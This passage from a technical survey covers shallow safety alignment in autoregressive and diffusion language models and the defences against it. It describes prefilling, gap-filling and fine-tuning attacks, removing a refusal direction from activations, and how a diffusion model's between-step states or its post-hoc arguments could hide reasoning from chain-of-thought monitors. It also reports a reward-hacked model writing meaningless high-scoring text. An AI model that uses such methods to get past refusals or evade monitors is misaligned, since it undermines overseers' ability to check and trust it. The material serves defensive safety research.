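$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h^{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

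Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its normal behaviour. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.2. The recovery examples read strangely because they break off partway through an instruction and then refuse.

With only 256 such examples, the success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against attacks that don't prefill the answer. The success rate of automatically optimised prompts fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of unusual sampling settings from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate against an older model on helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

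The second remedy is meant to protect against harmful fine-tuning. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. An aligned model gives a harmful opening a very low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest at those tokens.

Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied the usual gradient for the token at position $i$ by a weight:

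$$w_i=\frac{2}{1+\rho_i^{\beta_i}},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{p_\theta(y^i\mid x,y^{<i})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y^i\mid x,y^{<i})}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the token's current probability with its probability before fine-tuning, so every weight starts at 1. The constant $\beta_i$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all others. If a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is about 0.02 when $\beta_i$ is 2 and about 0.89 when $\beta_i$ is 0.1. So fine-tuning soon stops changing the probabilities of tokens two to five but can keep changing those of later tokens.

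After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss, the Llama model gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. It learned harmless tasks nearly as well as usual, with the largest drop in school mathematics (37.4% instead of 41.7%). The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. It does not protect open weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss.

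### Deeper refusals in later autoregressive models

Researchers have since found other ways to extend refusals beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference data in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Suppression averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to internalise a safe role instead of a stock refusal, and reports that this lowered the success rate of prefilling on Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 6.74% to 1.86%. The starting rate is far below Llama 2's, so some newer models may already be less shallow, although the tests differ.

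Progress is uneven across models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of training models against adversarial prompts and tests it on prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The attacks' average success rate over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% for three of the models, so it averaged at least 46% for the other two. The paper concludes that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

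Training on bad openings can also make models less safe on ordinary prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When prefills arguing for the unsafe course were added to the training data, one model's score for recognising risks in its reasoning rose from 62.9 to 75.1 under adversarial prefilling. With ordinary prompts, however, both models tested scored lower on all three safety measures.

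*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's activations often reflect the harm in a partial answer even when the model doesn't refuse to continue. Its method reinserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the answer. The activations at these markers separate harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than those at the generated tokens, and the separation grows as the answer gets longer. The method needs a position that comes after all the text generated so far. LLaDA has no such position when run without blocks, so anyone adapting the method to it would have to decide where to put the markers.

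The finding most relevant to diffusion models comes from *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), which attributes the weakness to a model's tendency to stay consistent with text it has already written. In its experiments, giving Llama 2 the recovery training of Qi and colleagues sharply reduced the success of prefills but helped much less when harmful text appeared later in the answer. A model can therefore learn to recover from a bad opening without learning to recover from bad text elsewhere. Training on insertions at random positions gave the best protection against harmful text later in the answer and remained competitive against prefills.

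### Whether users can still prefill answers

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling, for example to make Claude answer in a fixed data format. Anthropic did not support prefilling with extended thinking. Laravel News reported that Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error when a request contains a prefilled answer. Later Claude models do the same, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a software framework that had to work around the change.

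Removing prefilling from one company's service does not end the problem. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models and 8 commercial ones, warns about services that let users set the beginning of a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers without asking a provider, so the defence has to be in the model's weights.

Some models can also detect that someone else wrote part of their answer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, inserted answers that contradicted the preferences a model usually states. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of them with no false alarms, and models often reverted to their usual preferences. These tests did not involve harmful requests, so they do not show how well such detection protects against misuse. Detection may also distort safety evaluations, many of which rely on prefilled text.

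### Position in the text and step in the process

In an autoregressive model, the fifth token of an answer is also the fifth one generated, and the model always has the four before it as context. We therefore cannot tell from the measurement by Qi and colleagues whether safety training acts on the beginning of the text or on the first steps of generation. Researchers can separate the two in a masked diffusion model, because its first step may fill a position anywhere in the answer.

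*A2D* repeats the measurement on the instruction-tuned LLaDA and on LLaDA 1.5. Its experimenters took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers from the LLaDA base model, and filled in each answer one token at a time. At each step they compared the aligned and base predictions for the next position to be filled, $i$, given the set $S$ of positions already filled:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\,i}_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h^S)\,\big\|\,p^{\,i}_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h^S)\big).$$

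The divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly in all three orders tested: left to right, by confidence, and at random. In the random order, the earliest steps fill positions throughout the answer, so the strong effect of safety training is not tied to the start of the text. It fades as more of the harmful answer becomes visible. LLaDA's alignment is therefore also shallow, but its depth has to be measured in steps rather than by position in the text.

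Changing the generation order does not make the model safe either. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, LLaDA's attack success rate stayed between 71.3% and 76.9% across five orders, including right to left. Dream's rate fell to 0.6% when it generated right to left, but only because it then produced mostly end-of-text symbols. The A2D team suspects this happens because Dream's training started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

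Text placed between masked positions can defeat an opening refusal, because the model must fit its answer around words that are already fixed. In the A2D paper, fine-tuning Dream on refusals cut the success rate of ordinary prefills from 64.0% to 34.4%, but the success rate of the gap-filling attack DIJA rose slightly, from 84.4% to 85.4%.

Although the architecture allows any order, these models still usually generate earlier positions at earlier steps. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) had LLaDA write 128-token answers in 32 steps. The average position of each step's new tokens moved almost linearly from left to right, for harmless and adversarial prompts alike. Dream and MMaDA showed a similar tendency. This pattern makes it easy to mistake an effect of step for one of position.

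### Training the middle of the answer

To find which part of an answer is most vulnerable, Xie and colleagues placed short phrases in LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions, either at the first token or at one of four later positions between the 40th and 160th tokens. When a compliant phrase was placed at the start, LLaDA often complied briefly and then refused. Phrases placed later led to more harmful answers, which they take as evidence that the middle of an answer matters more than its beginning.

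The phrases at the start expressed agreement, while the later ones announced the next step of a procedure, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of wording. The trend among the later positions is better evidence, because those phrases all came from one set.

Xie and colleagues also tested how much of the answer an attacker can control by changing only the prompt. An automated search for prompts made LLaDA begin with a chosen phrase in 33% of cases, but made the phrase appear at the thirtieth token in only 2%. They attribute this difference to LLaDA's tendency to generate text from left to right. If they are right, developers can focus training on a later part of the answer, which such an attacker can rarely control.

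Their method, middle-token safety alignment (MOSA), trains LLaDA to place a refusal between the 20th and the 60th token:

1. For a harmful question, LLaDA computes its token probabilities for this window.
2. The training program picks a refusal phrase $s^+$ that ends with an end-of-sentence marker, and a harmful phrase $s^-$.
3. It slides each phrase along the window and records the highest log-likelihood that the phrase reaches at any starting point $k$.
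4. It rewards the model for the difference between the two, and penalises it for moving away from the original model's predictions.

With $p_i$ for the prediction at position $i$, the reward in step 4 is

$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_{k+j-1}(s^+_j)\;-\;\max_k\sum_j\log p_{k+j-1}(s^-_j).$$

If an attack still produces a compliant opening, the end marker should limit the damage by stopping the answer within a few dozen tokens. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

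A control experiment strengthens the case for training the middle tokens. Xie and colleagues repeated the training with the reward moved to the first tokens and everything else unchanged, then ran eight attacks that work through the prompt. The attacks' average success rate on a set of harmful questions was 73.3% for the original LLaDA, 29.6% after training the first tokens and 6.8% after MOSA. Accuracy in school mathematics fell only from 69.8% to 68.3%. MOSA did worst against an attack that hides the harmful request behind metaphors, which succeeded 14.3% of the time.

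These results cover one model and attackers who can change only the prompt. An attacker who can write in the answer field can reach the middle of the answer directly, which removes the advantage MOSA relies on.

### Recovery from contaminated steps

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, test how vulnerable LLaDA is at different steps of generation. They had it write 128-token answers in 128 steps, but started it partway through with some randomly placed tokens of a harmful answer already fixed. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 2.0% of the requests with no such tokens, 17.3% with one, 44.0% with four and 88.7% with 16.

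The explanation closely follows that of Qi and colleagues. Safety training teaches a diffusion model to answer safely when every position is masked, but it never covers answers that already contain some harmful text. A harmful answer can therefore still be likely once part of it has been filled in. LLaDA also cannot delete the harmful words, because the tokens it has kept stay fixed.

In a small experiment on one harmful request, Yamabe and Sakuma fixed a single word in the middle of LLaDA's answer and added up the probabilities of common refusal phrases. Some words unrelated to the request lowered this sum, while words that named the harm did not consistently lower it. Refusals often name the harm, so such words fit LLaDA's usual refusal wording. LLaDA's refusals thus seem to depend partly on whether the visible words could belong to a standard refusal, not only on whether those words are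 harmful.

Recovery Alignment, their defence, trains the model from contaminated states:

1. The training program takes a harmful request and a harmful answer from an existing dataset.
2. It keeps some randomly chosen tokens of the answer and masks the rest.
3. The model fills in the masked positions over the remaining steps.
4. A second model scores the finished answer for safety and usefulness.
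5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ with its kept positions in the set $S$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat y)\big],\qquad \hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h^S),$$

where $\hat y$ is the finished answer and $R$ its score. The number of kept tokens grows steadily during training. Starting with the hardest states made learning fail, and keeping too many tokens led the model to write meaningless text that still earned a high score.

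The table shows attack success rates on LLaDA. The third row is the control, which uses the same scoring model but always starts from a fully masked answer.

| Further training (Yamabe and Sakuma) | No attack | 4 harmful tokens fixed | 16 fixed | 32 fixed | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.0% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| MOSA | 0.0% | 24.0% | 79.7% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| From full masks only | 1.7% | 22.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
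| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 35.7% |

The large gap between the last two rows comes from training on contaminated states. MOSA does no better than the control once 16 tokens are fixed, which fits its design, since it also starts from full masks.

Recovery Alignment is much weaker when a quarter of the answer is already harmful. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that a safe and coherent answer is hardly possible around so many fixed words. Recovery is easier with an autoregressive model, which can always add a refusal after the harmful text. It might also be easier with DiffusionGemma than with LLaDA, because DiffusionGemma can replace accepted tokens while a canvas is open. However, none of the three defences in this section was tested on DiffusionGemma.

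The training also helps against attackers who only change the prompt. On LLaDA, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.3% to 10.0%, and that of a multi-turn attack fell from 81.3% to 45.0%. ReNeLLM, which disguises the request by rewriting it, still succeeded 72.3% of the time, down from 92.7%. Average accuracy on eleven capability tests hardly changed, though accuracy on one programming test fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. MMaDA complied with 79.7% of plain harmful requests before the training and 3.3% after it, but DIJA still succeeded against the trained model 70.0% of the time.

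### An end-of-text signal at any masked position

The A2D method trains the model to stop adding to harmful words, which is a simpler task than writing a safe answer around them. Training uses the ordinary masked diffusion loss, but the correct prediction at every hidden position is the end-of-text symbol if the answer is harmful and the original token if it is safe. If "The nurse locked the medicine cabinet" belonged to a harmful answer and "nurse" and "medicine" were hidden, the model would learn to predict end-of-text in both places.

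The mask ratio varies at random, so training covers both nearly empty and nearly complete answers. The safe examples include refusals of harmful requests, which keeps the model from treating every answer to such a request as harmful. *A2D* used 30,000 examples in total and compared the method with ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts.

| Model and attack (*A2D*) | Original | Refusal training | A2D |
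|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, prefill | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5, prefill | 67.7% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5, DIJA | 82.7% | 80.6% | 3.5% |
| Dream, prefill | 64.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Dream, DIJA | 84.4% | 85.4% | 0.0% |

Attack success rates were also near zero when almost all of the harmful answer was already in place, a harder case than the one that defeated Recovery Alignment half the time. When the team repeated the KL measurement on LLaDA 1.5, the divergence from the base model now stayed high throughout the process in all three orders. Disguised requests remain the weak point, as they were for MOSA and Recovery Alignment. ReNeLLM still succeeded 16.7% of the time on LLaDA and 22.1% on LLaDA 1.5.

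The choice of symbol affects capability more than safety. When "the", a rare word or an unused symbol replaced end-of-text, DIJA's success rate stayed at or below 3.1%, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.2% to between 55.3% and 60.5%. A2D uses LLaDA's existing tendency to pad its answers with end-of-text symbols.

Models trained with A2D refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of prompts that only sound dangerous. On 70 longer prompts of this kind, A2D lowered the share that LLaDA answered from 55.7% to 47.1% but raised LLaDA 1.5's share from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream answered very few with or without A2D. Ordinary refusal training did worse on all three models.

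The probability of the end-of-text symbol can also serve as a warning. If it exceeds 0.9 at the leftmost masked position in the first step, the system can stop immediately. This made refusals six times as fast, but the system also refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The check uses only the leftmost position because a short, harmless reply also has end-of-text symbols further along. The first position is therefore still somewhat useful for detecting a warning, even in a model that need not write it first.

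On the JailbreakBench questions, A2D cut DIJA's success rate against LLaDA from 87.5% to 1.3%, while Recovery Alignment cut it from 92.0% to 35.7%. The larger drop may not mean A2D is the stronger defence, because its answers were 512 tokens long, those in the Recovery Alignment experiment were 128, and neither team tested the other's method. Recovery Alignment is meant to produce a readable safe answer, whereas A2D leaves a blank or an answer that breaks off, which a developer would need to explain to users.

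### What carried over from autoregressive models

The diagnoses behind the three defences conflict less than they seem to, because Xie and colleagues varied the position of a planted phrase, Yamabe and Sakuma varied the number of harmful tokens fixed at random positions, and the A2D team varied the order of filling. A phrase in the middle may do more damage than one at the start, and a larger amount of harmful text may do more damage wherever it lies. Researchers could separate the effects of position and amount by placing the same phrases at every position and varying how much of the surrounding answer is already fixed.

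The evidence for the step is currently stronger, because the decline in divergence appeared in every generation order and training on partly filled answers helped, while training the middle did not. DiffuGuard also treats the first steps as decisive and adds randomness to the sampler's earliest choices.

The opening refusal did not transfer to diffusion models because it acts on the first token, which a diffusion model need not generate first. Teaching a diffusion model to begin with "I cannot" still helps when the whole answer is masked, but it provides little protection once other words are in place.

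Recovery training did carry over, with one change. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse after a prefix $h^{\le k}$, while Yamabe and Sakuma trained one to answer safely given any set of tokens $h^S$. A prefix is one such set, which may be why A2D, trained on randomly masked answers, also stopped ordinary prefills. In the insertion experiments on Llama 2, an autoregressive model, training on harmful text at random positions also gave broader protection than training on harmful openings alone. Recovery from arbitrary partial answers is therefore worth studying whichever kind of model becomes dominant.

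DiffusionGemma might need both the old and new forms of the defence. Its finished canvases are a fixed prefix, so if the first canvas is harmful, the model must recover in the second, much as Llama 2 must after a harmful prefix. Within a canvas, DiffusionGemma uses random tokens instead of masks, so A2D's training target would have to apply to the positions those tokens fill.

No one appears to have adapted the protection of early tokens during fine-tuning to diffusion models. A natural version for LLaDA would make $\beta$ depend on the mask ratio $t$ instead of the position, constraining the model strongly when nearly everything is masked and weakly later. This would protect the early steps, where most of LLaDA's alignment lies, according to the A2D measurements. A model already trained with A2D would need the constraint at every mask ratio, because its refusals no longer depend on the early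 steps alone.

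## Steering and reading a model while it generates

Refusal training often still affects a model's token probabilities even when an attack gets past it. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the first-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, an autoregressive model, under an automatically optimised attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely opening, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, still ranked among the top candidates. A developer can make such words more likely while the model writes, without changing its weights. This is one form of steering, which means changing a model's token probabilities or internal activations during generation.

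### Shifting the first token probabilities

SafeDecoding runs the original model alongside an "expert", a copy with stronger refusals. To make the expert, Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, kept only the answers that GPT-4 judged to be refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on them. Each answer then begins as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
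2. The decoding program goes down the two ranked lists until they have at least $c$ tokens in common. Only these shared tokens remain candidates.
3. It shifts the original model's probabilities in the direction of the expert's, rescales them to add up to one, and picks a token.
4. After $m$ tokens, the original model continues alone.

For a candidate token $v$ at position $n$, with $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta'$ for the expert, the shift in step 3 is

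$$P_n(v)\;\propto\;p_\theta(v\mid x,y^{<n})+\alpha\big(p_{\theta'}(v\mid x,y^{<n})-p_\theta(v\mid x,y^{<n})\big).$$

Xu and colleagues set $c=5$, $\alpha=3$ and $m=2$. An $\alpha$ of 1 would give the expert's probabilities, so 3 goes well past them. The table shows the calculation for the first token of an answer to a harmful request, using invented probabilities. Negative values count as zero here because a probability cannot be negative.

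| First token | Original | Expert | After the shift | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.02 | −1.54 | 0 |
| "Here" | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.17 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| "As" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

"Sure" falls to zero probability, and the three refusal openings share all of it. On a harmless question, the two models assign mostly similar probabilities, so the shift changes little.

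Steering cut the success rates of six attacks on Vicuna from 40–100% to 0–9%. Llama 2 already refused most of the attacks, and the highest success rate against it fell from 32% to 4%. On a ten-point test of following instructions, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues steered only the first two tokens because steering every token would take more computation and could make the models too cautious.

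Because the method stops so early, the model can refuse at first and then comply, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. The attack success rates come from a search for standard refusal phrases, which would count such a response as a refusal, so they may overstate how well the method works. But GPT-4 also rated the answers as less harmful when the method was used. Under one role-play attack that the six rival defences barely affected, Vicuna's average harmfulness rating fell from 3.62 to 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

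### What replaces the next token

The rule in SafeDecoding refers to a prefix and acts on the first two tokens, so the method is autoregressive-specific. The arithmetic itself is easy to adapt, because a developer could apply the same shift at each of LLaDA's masked positions. If $S$ is the set of positions already filled, the rule for a masked position $i$ becomes

$$P_i(v)\;\propto\;p_\theta^{\,i}(v\mid x,y^S)+\alpha\big(p_{\theta'}^{\,i}(v\mid x,y^S)-p_\theta^{\,i}(v\mid x,y^S)\big).$$

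It is harder to decide whether the two leftmost positions or the first two denoising steps should replace "the first two tokens". The *A2D* measurements favour the denoising steps, because LLaDA's safety training had its strongest effect in the earliest steps, even when the positions filled in those steps were scattered across the answer. If LLaDA generates in short blocks from left to right, the two choices are nearly the same.

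Shifting many positions at once can also mix two different refusals together, a problem SafeDecoding does not have. Suppose the shifted probabilities allow two refusals, "I cannot" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry, but" with probability 0.4. An autoregressive model would choose the second word to fit the first. A diffusion model that fills both positions independently in the same step would combine the start of one refusal with the end of the other 48% of the time. A developer could avoid this by keeping only one new token per step while the steering is active.

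The shift would also affect which tokens the model fixes first. Low-confidence remasking keeps the tokens the model predicts with the most confidence, so if the shift made "Sorry" almost certain at some position, that token would tend to stay. This might offset the loss of refusal openings that DiffuGuard was designed to correct.

In DiffusionGemma, two steered steps may not be enough, because later steps can revoke an accepted token. Steering also adds proportionally more computation. For an autoregressive answer of 200 tokens, the expert runs in two of 200 passes. DiffusionGemma needs about 12 passes for a canvas, so running the expert in two of them adds about a sixth to that canvas's computation.

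The rule works with any expert that shares the original model's vocabulary, so a model trained with A2D or Recovery Alignment could replace an expert that has only learned to open with a refusal. A developer might combine the two models, rather than deploy the safer one on its own, to limit any loss of capability, since the original model would still write most of the answer.

### Adding a refusal direction to the activations

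Steering can also act inside the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, describe the usual recipe and apply it to three autoregressive models. For a chosen layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, one averages the activations $h$ over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and takes the difference:

$$s=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{harm}}}h_i^{\ell}(p)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q\in D_{\text{safe}}}h_i^{\ell}(q).$$

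During generation, the software adds this vector to the activations at that layer, at every position of the prompt and of the growing answer:

$$h^{\ell}\leftarrow h^{\ell}+\alpha s.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes refusal more likely. If activations consisted of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0). With $\alpha=1$, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) would become (3.5, 0.5). Its first number, the only one that differs between the two averages, would then be closer to the harmful average.

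The direction is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and computing it does not require a prefix, a training loss or next-token probabilities. Generation order only affects where developers can read the direction. Chat models put fixed markers before and after each user message. Under causal attention, a marker's activations cannot depend on later text, so the markers before the message have the same activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference is zero. Developers of autoregressive models therefore read the direction from the markers after the message.

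Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the method to LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA. They used 128 harmful requests that the model refused and 128 harmless ones. They needed only one pass over each prompt and did not have to simulate denoising. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and marker, scaled it to length one, and chose the candidate that performed best on 32 further requests.

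To test whether refusals depend on this direction, they removed it from the activations at all layers, positions and denoising steps, then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table shows how many requests the models refused.

| Requests refused (Shnaidman and colleagues) | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 97% | 98% | 26% |
| Without the direction, read after the user's message | 0% | 7% | 16% |
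| Without the direction, read before the user's message | 4% | 6% | 12% |

For the two LLaDA models, one direction accounts for nearly all refusals. Llama Guard 2's ratings support this, since the share of LLaDA's answers it rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. MMaDA rarely refuses to begin with, so its results are weaker evidence about the direction. The last row shows the effect of bidirectional attention. LLaDA's markers before the message carry nearly as much information about the request as those after it.

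Adding the direction to strengthen refusals is the interesting use for safety, but Shnaidman and colleagues did not test it. It seems likely to work, because in autoregressive models the same direction can both induce and suppress refusals. However, adding the direction requires choosing a strength, $\alpha$, while removing it does not. If $\alpha$ is too small, adding the direction would have no effect, and if it is too large, the model could produce broken text, as happened with DiffuGuard in some tests on Dream.

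Adding the direction to every conversation would also be a poor defence. Cheng and colleagues measured how well it induced refusals of harmless prompts, and developers want to avoid such refusals. A practical system needs to steer only on suspicious requests, and an activation probe like the one Lee, Han and Kim fitted to LLaDA and Dream could detect those requests.

In the timing experiments on LLaDA, intervening in the first few steps of each block had much more effect than intervening in the last few, and the first block alone accounted for most of the effect. Changes at prompt positions had more effect than changes at answer positions. If adding the direction as a defence follows the same pattern, a developer could steer only briefly at the start. DiffusionGemma encodes the prompt once and reuses the result, so steering during that one pass might influence every later step.

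### Refitting the direction for each model

The directions carried over between languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts lowered LLaDA's refusal rate on Chinese requests to 1%, and removing one computed from Chinese prompts lowered its refusal rate on English requests to 3%. But Shnaidman and colleagues measured no change in refusals when they applied LLaDA's direction to Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model. They conclude that safety representations depend on the architecture.

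The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because it did not test whether a direction from one autoregressive model works in another. It might not, since the best directions that Cheng and colleagues found in their three models came from different layers (15, 12 and 20), each at a different marker. A better test of generation order would apply Qwen2.5-7B's direction to Dream, which was initialized with that model's weights.

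The method for computing a direction carries over to diffusion models, even if an existing direction does not. The distinction matters little to a developer, because computing a new direction takes 256 prompts and one pass for each.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a possible reason why the recipe is so robust. Attention determines which positions a token draws on and what information it takes from them. When the researchers froze the choice of positions at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, so refusal steering works mainly through the information that attention passes along. Switching from causal to bidirectional attention changes which positions are available, which may be the part of attention that steering depends on least. This remains a conjecture for LLaDA because the experiments covered only autoregressive models.

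### Opaque serial depth

The third method used during generation is to monitor what the model writes without intervening. Many current models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of misuse or deception. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, such monitoring worked substantially better than looking only at actions and final outputs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

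A monitor that reads a finished chain of thought is order-agnostic under the four questions, and it would run on DiffusionGemma's output without modification. But a change of architecture can also affect how much the text reveals, which the four questions don't cover. An autoregressive model makes one pass through the network per token, and any reasoning too long for one pass has to go through written words. DiffusionGemma can revise a canvas in up to 48 passes, and it carries more than words from one pass to the next.

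In their June 2026 audit of DiffusionGemma for Google DeepMind, Engels and colleagues measured the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that does not pass through a state people can interpret. To find it, researchers write the model and its sampler as a circuit of elementary operations, mark the readable points, and look for the longest path that avoids them. Work done in parallel adds little to this depth. For example, summing a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds if each round adds them in pairs. The depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the context length.

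| Model (Engels and colleagues) | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, same size | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the full 48 steps. The figures imply that each additional step adds 12,435 to the path, so at DiffusionGemma's usual 12 to 16 steps, its path would be about eight to ten times as long as Gemma 4's. These numbers measure how much unseen reasoning a model has room for, but they don't show that it does any.

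### The token-bottleneck test

Whether 1.1 or 28.6 is the better figure depends on what passes between the steps. One part is the canvas of tokens, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position, which summarises the model's previous prediction there:

$$S_i=\sum_v q_i(v)\,e_v.$$

Here $q_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. If the model gives "nurse" 0.7 and "doctor" 0.2, the vector is mostly a blend of those two words' embeddings. But the remaining 0.1 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary in tiny probabilities, and their pattern could carry information that no reader would notice.

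Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs that information. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the top $k$ tokens and gave all the others equal probability. On programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, DiffusionGemma scored as well with $k = 8$ as without the restriction. Keeping only the probabilities above 0.03 worked equally well.

Engels and colleagues then checked whether a person could make sense of the surviving tokens by comparing them with the finished text on 800 real user prompts. A token counted as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, the final word at its position or at one of the ten positions on either side. With the threshold of 0.03, over 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. Most of what passes between steps thus seems to be guesses about the text.

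The top-eight version looks worse by this measure, especially in late steps. By then the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are improbable and have no obvious connection to the text. They may be noise, but Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that they convey hidden reasoning. The threshold version therefore supports the figure of 1.1 better.

Even so, the tests leave some gaps. An average over benchmarks could hide a few problems where the discarded information matters. Matching a nearby word is also a fairly lenient standard, since a comma or "the" will often match by chance. And a readable token may still mislead people, just as a written chain of thought can.

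### What the finished text leaves out

Within a canvas, word order no longer shows the order of the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step it favoured 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the reasoning to the right of its answer, then changed 9 to the correct answer, 8.

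A model could also, in principle, settle on an answer at the end of a canvas and then fill in a plausible argument before it. Someone reading the finished text would assume that the argument led to the answer. It is unclear how often DiffusionGemma does this, but Engels and colleagues point out that diffusion makes it easier to investigate, because a record of the steps shows when the answer settled.

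In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" for any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The task is harmless, but it shows that the final text can omit part of the calculation, so a monitor may sometimes need the intermediate predictions as well.

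Those predictions can be hard to read. Early in generating its answer to the question about squares, DiffusionGemma assigned probability to both a one-digit and a two-digit answer. Every later word sat one position further along in the two-digit version, so the most probable token at each position could come from either version. Engels and colleagues found this kind of overlap only where the spacing was still unsettled, and they found no convincing case of competition between two sentences with different meanings.

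Reading every step would also take a lot of compute. A canvas of 256 tokens that takes 12 steps produces 3,072 sets of predictions, and a monitor would have to process at least some of them. Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out tokens that repeat or resemble the final text. They also think access to the alternatives a model considered might give a monitor more information than an autoregressive model's chain of thought would, but they did not test this.

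### Monitorability across several canvases

To compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 in practice, Engels and colleagues adapted OpenAI's published evaluations, which come in three kinds. The first changes the input in a controlled way and tests whether a monitor can detect from the output that the change affected the model's reasoning. The second uses problems with a known set of possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and tests whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The third tests for signs of cheating on tasks with no honest solution.

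The two models were about equally monitorable. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought in every evaluation. If anything, this should have made it harder to monitor, because OpenAI had found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

The result is less informative about the most worrying behaviour. DiffusionGemma never cheated in the only available test of the third kind, so a monitor had nothing to detect. Engels and colleagues also excluded five of the tests that change the input, because at least one of the models did not react enough to the change.

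A more basic limit is that the chains of thought spanned many canvases, and DiffusionGemma works much like an autoregressive model from one canvas to the next. Reasoning that fits within 256 tokens could be harder to monitor, and Engels and colleagues propose new evaluations for that case.

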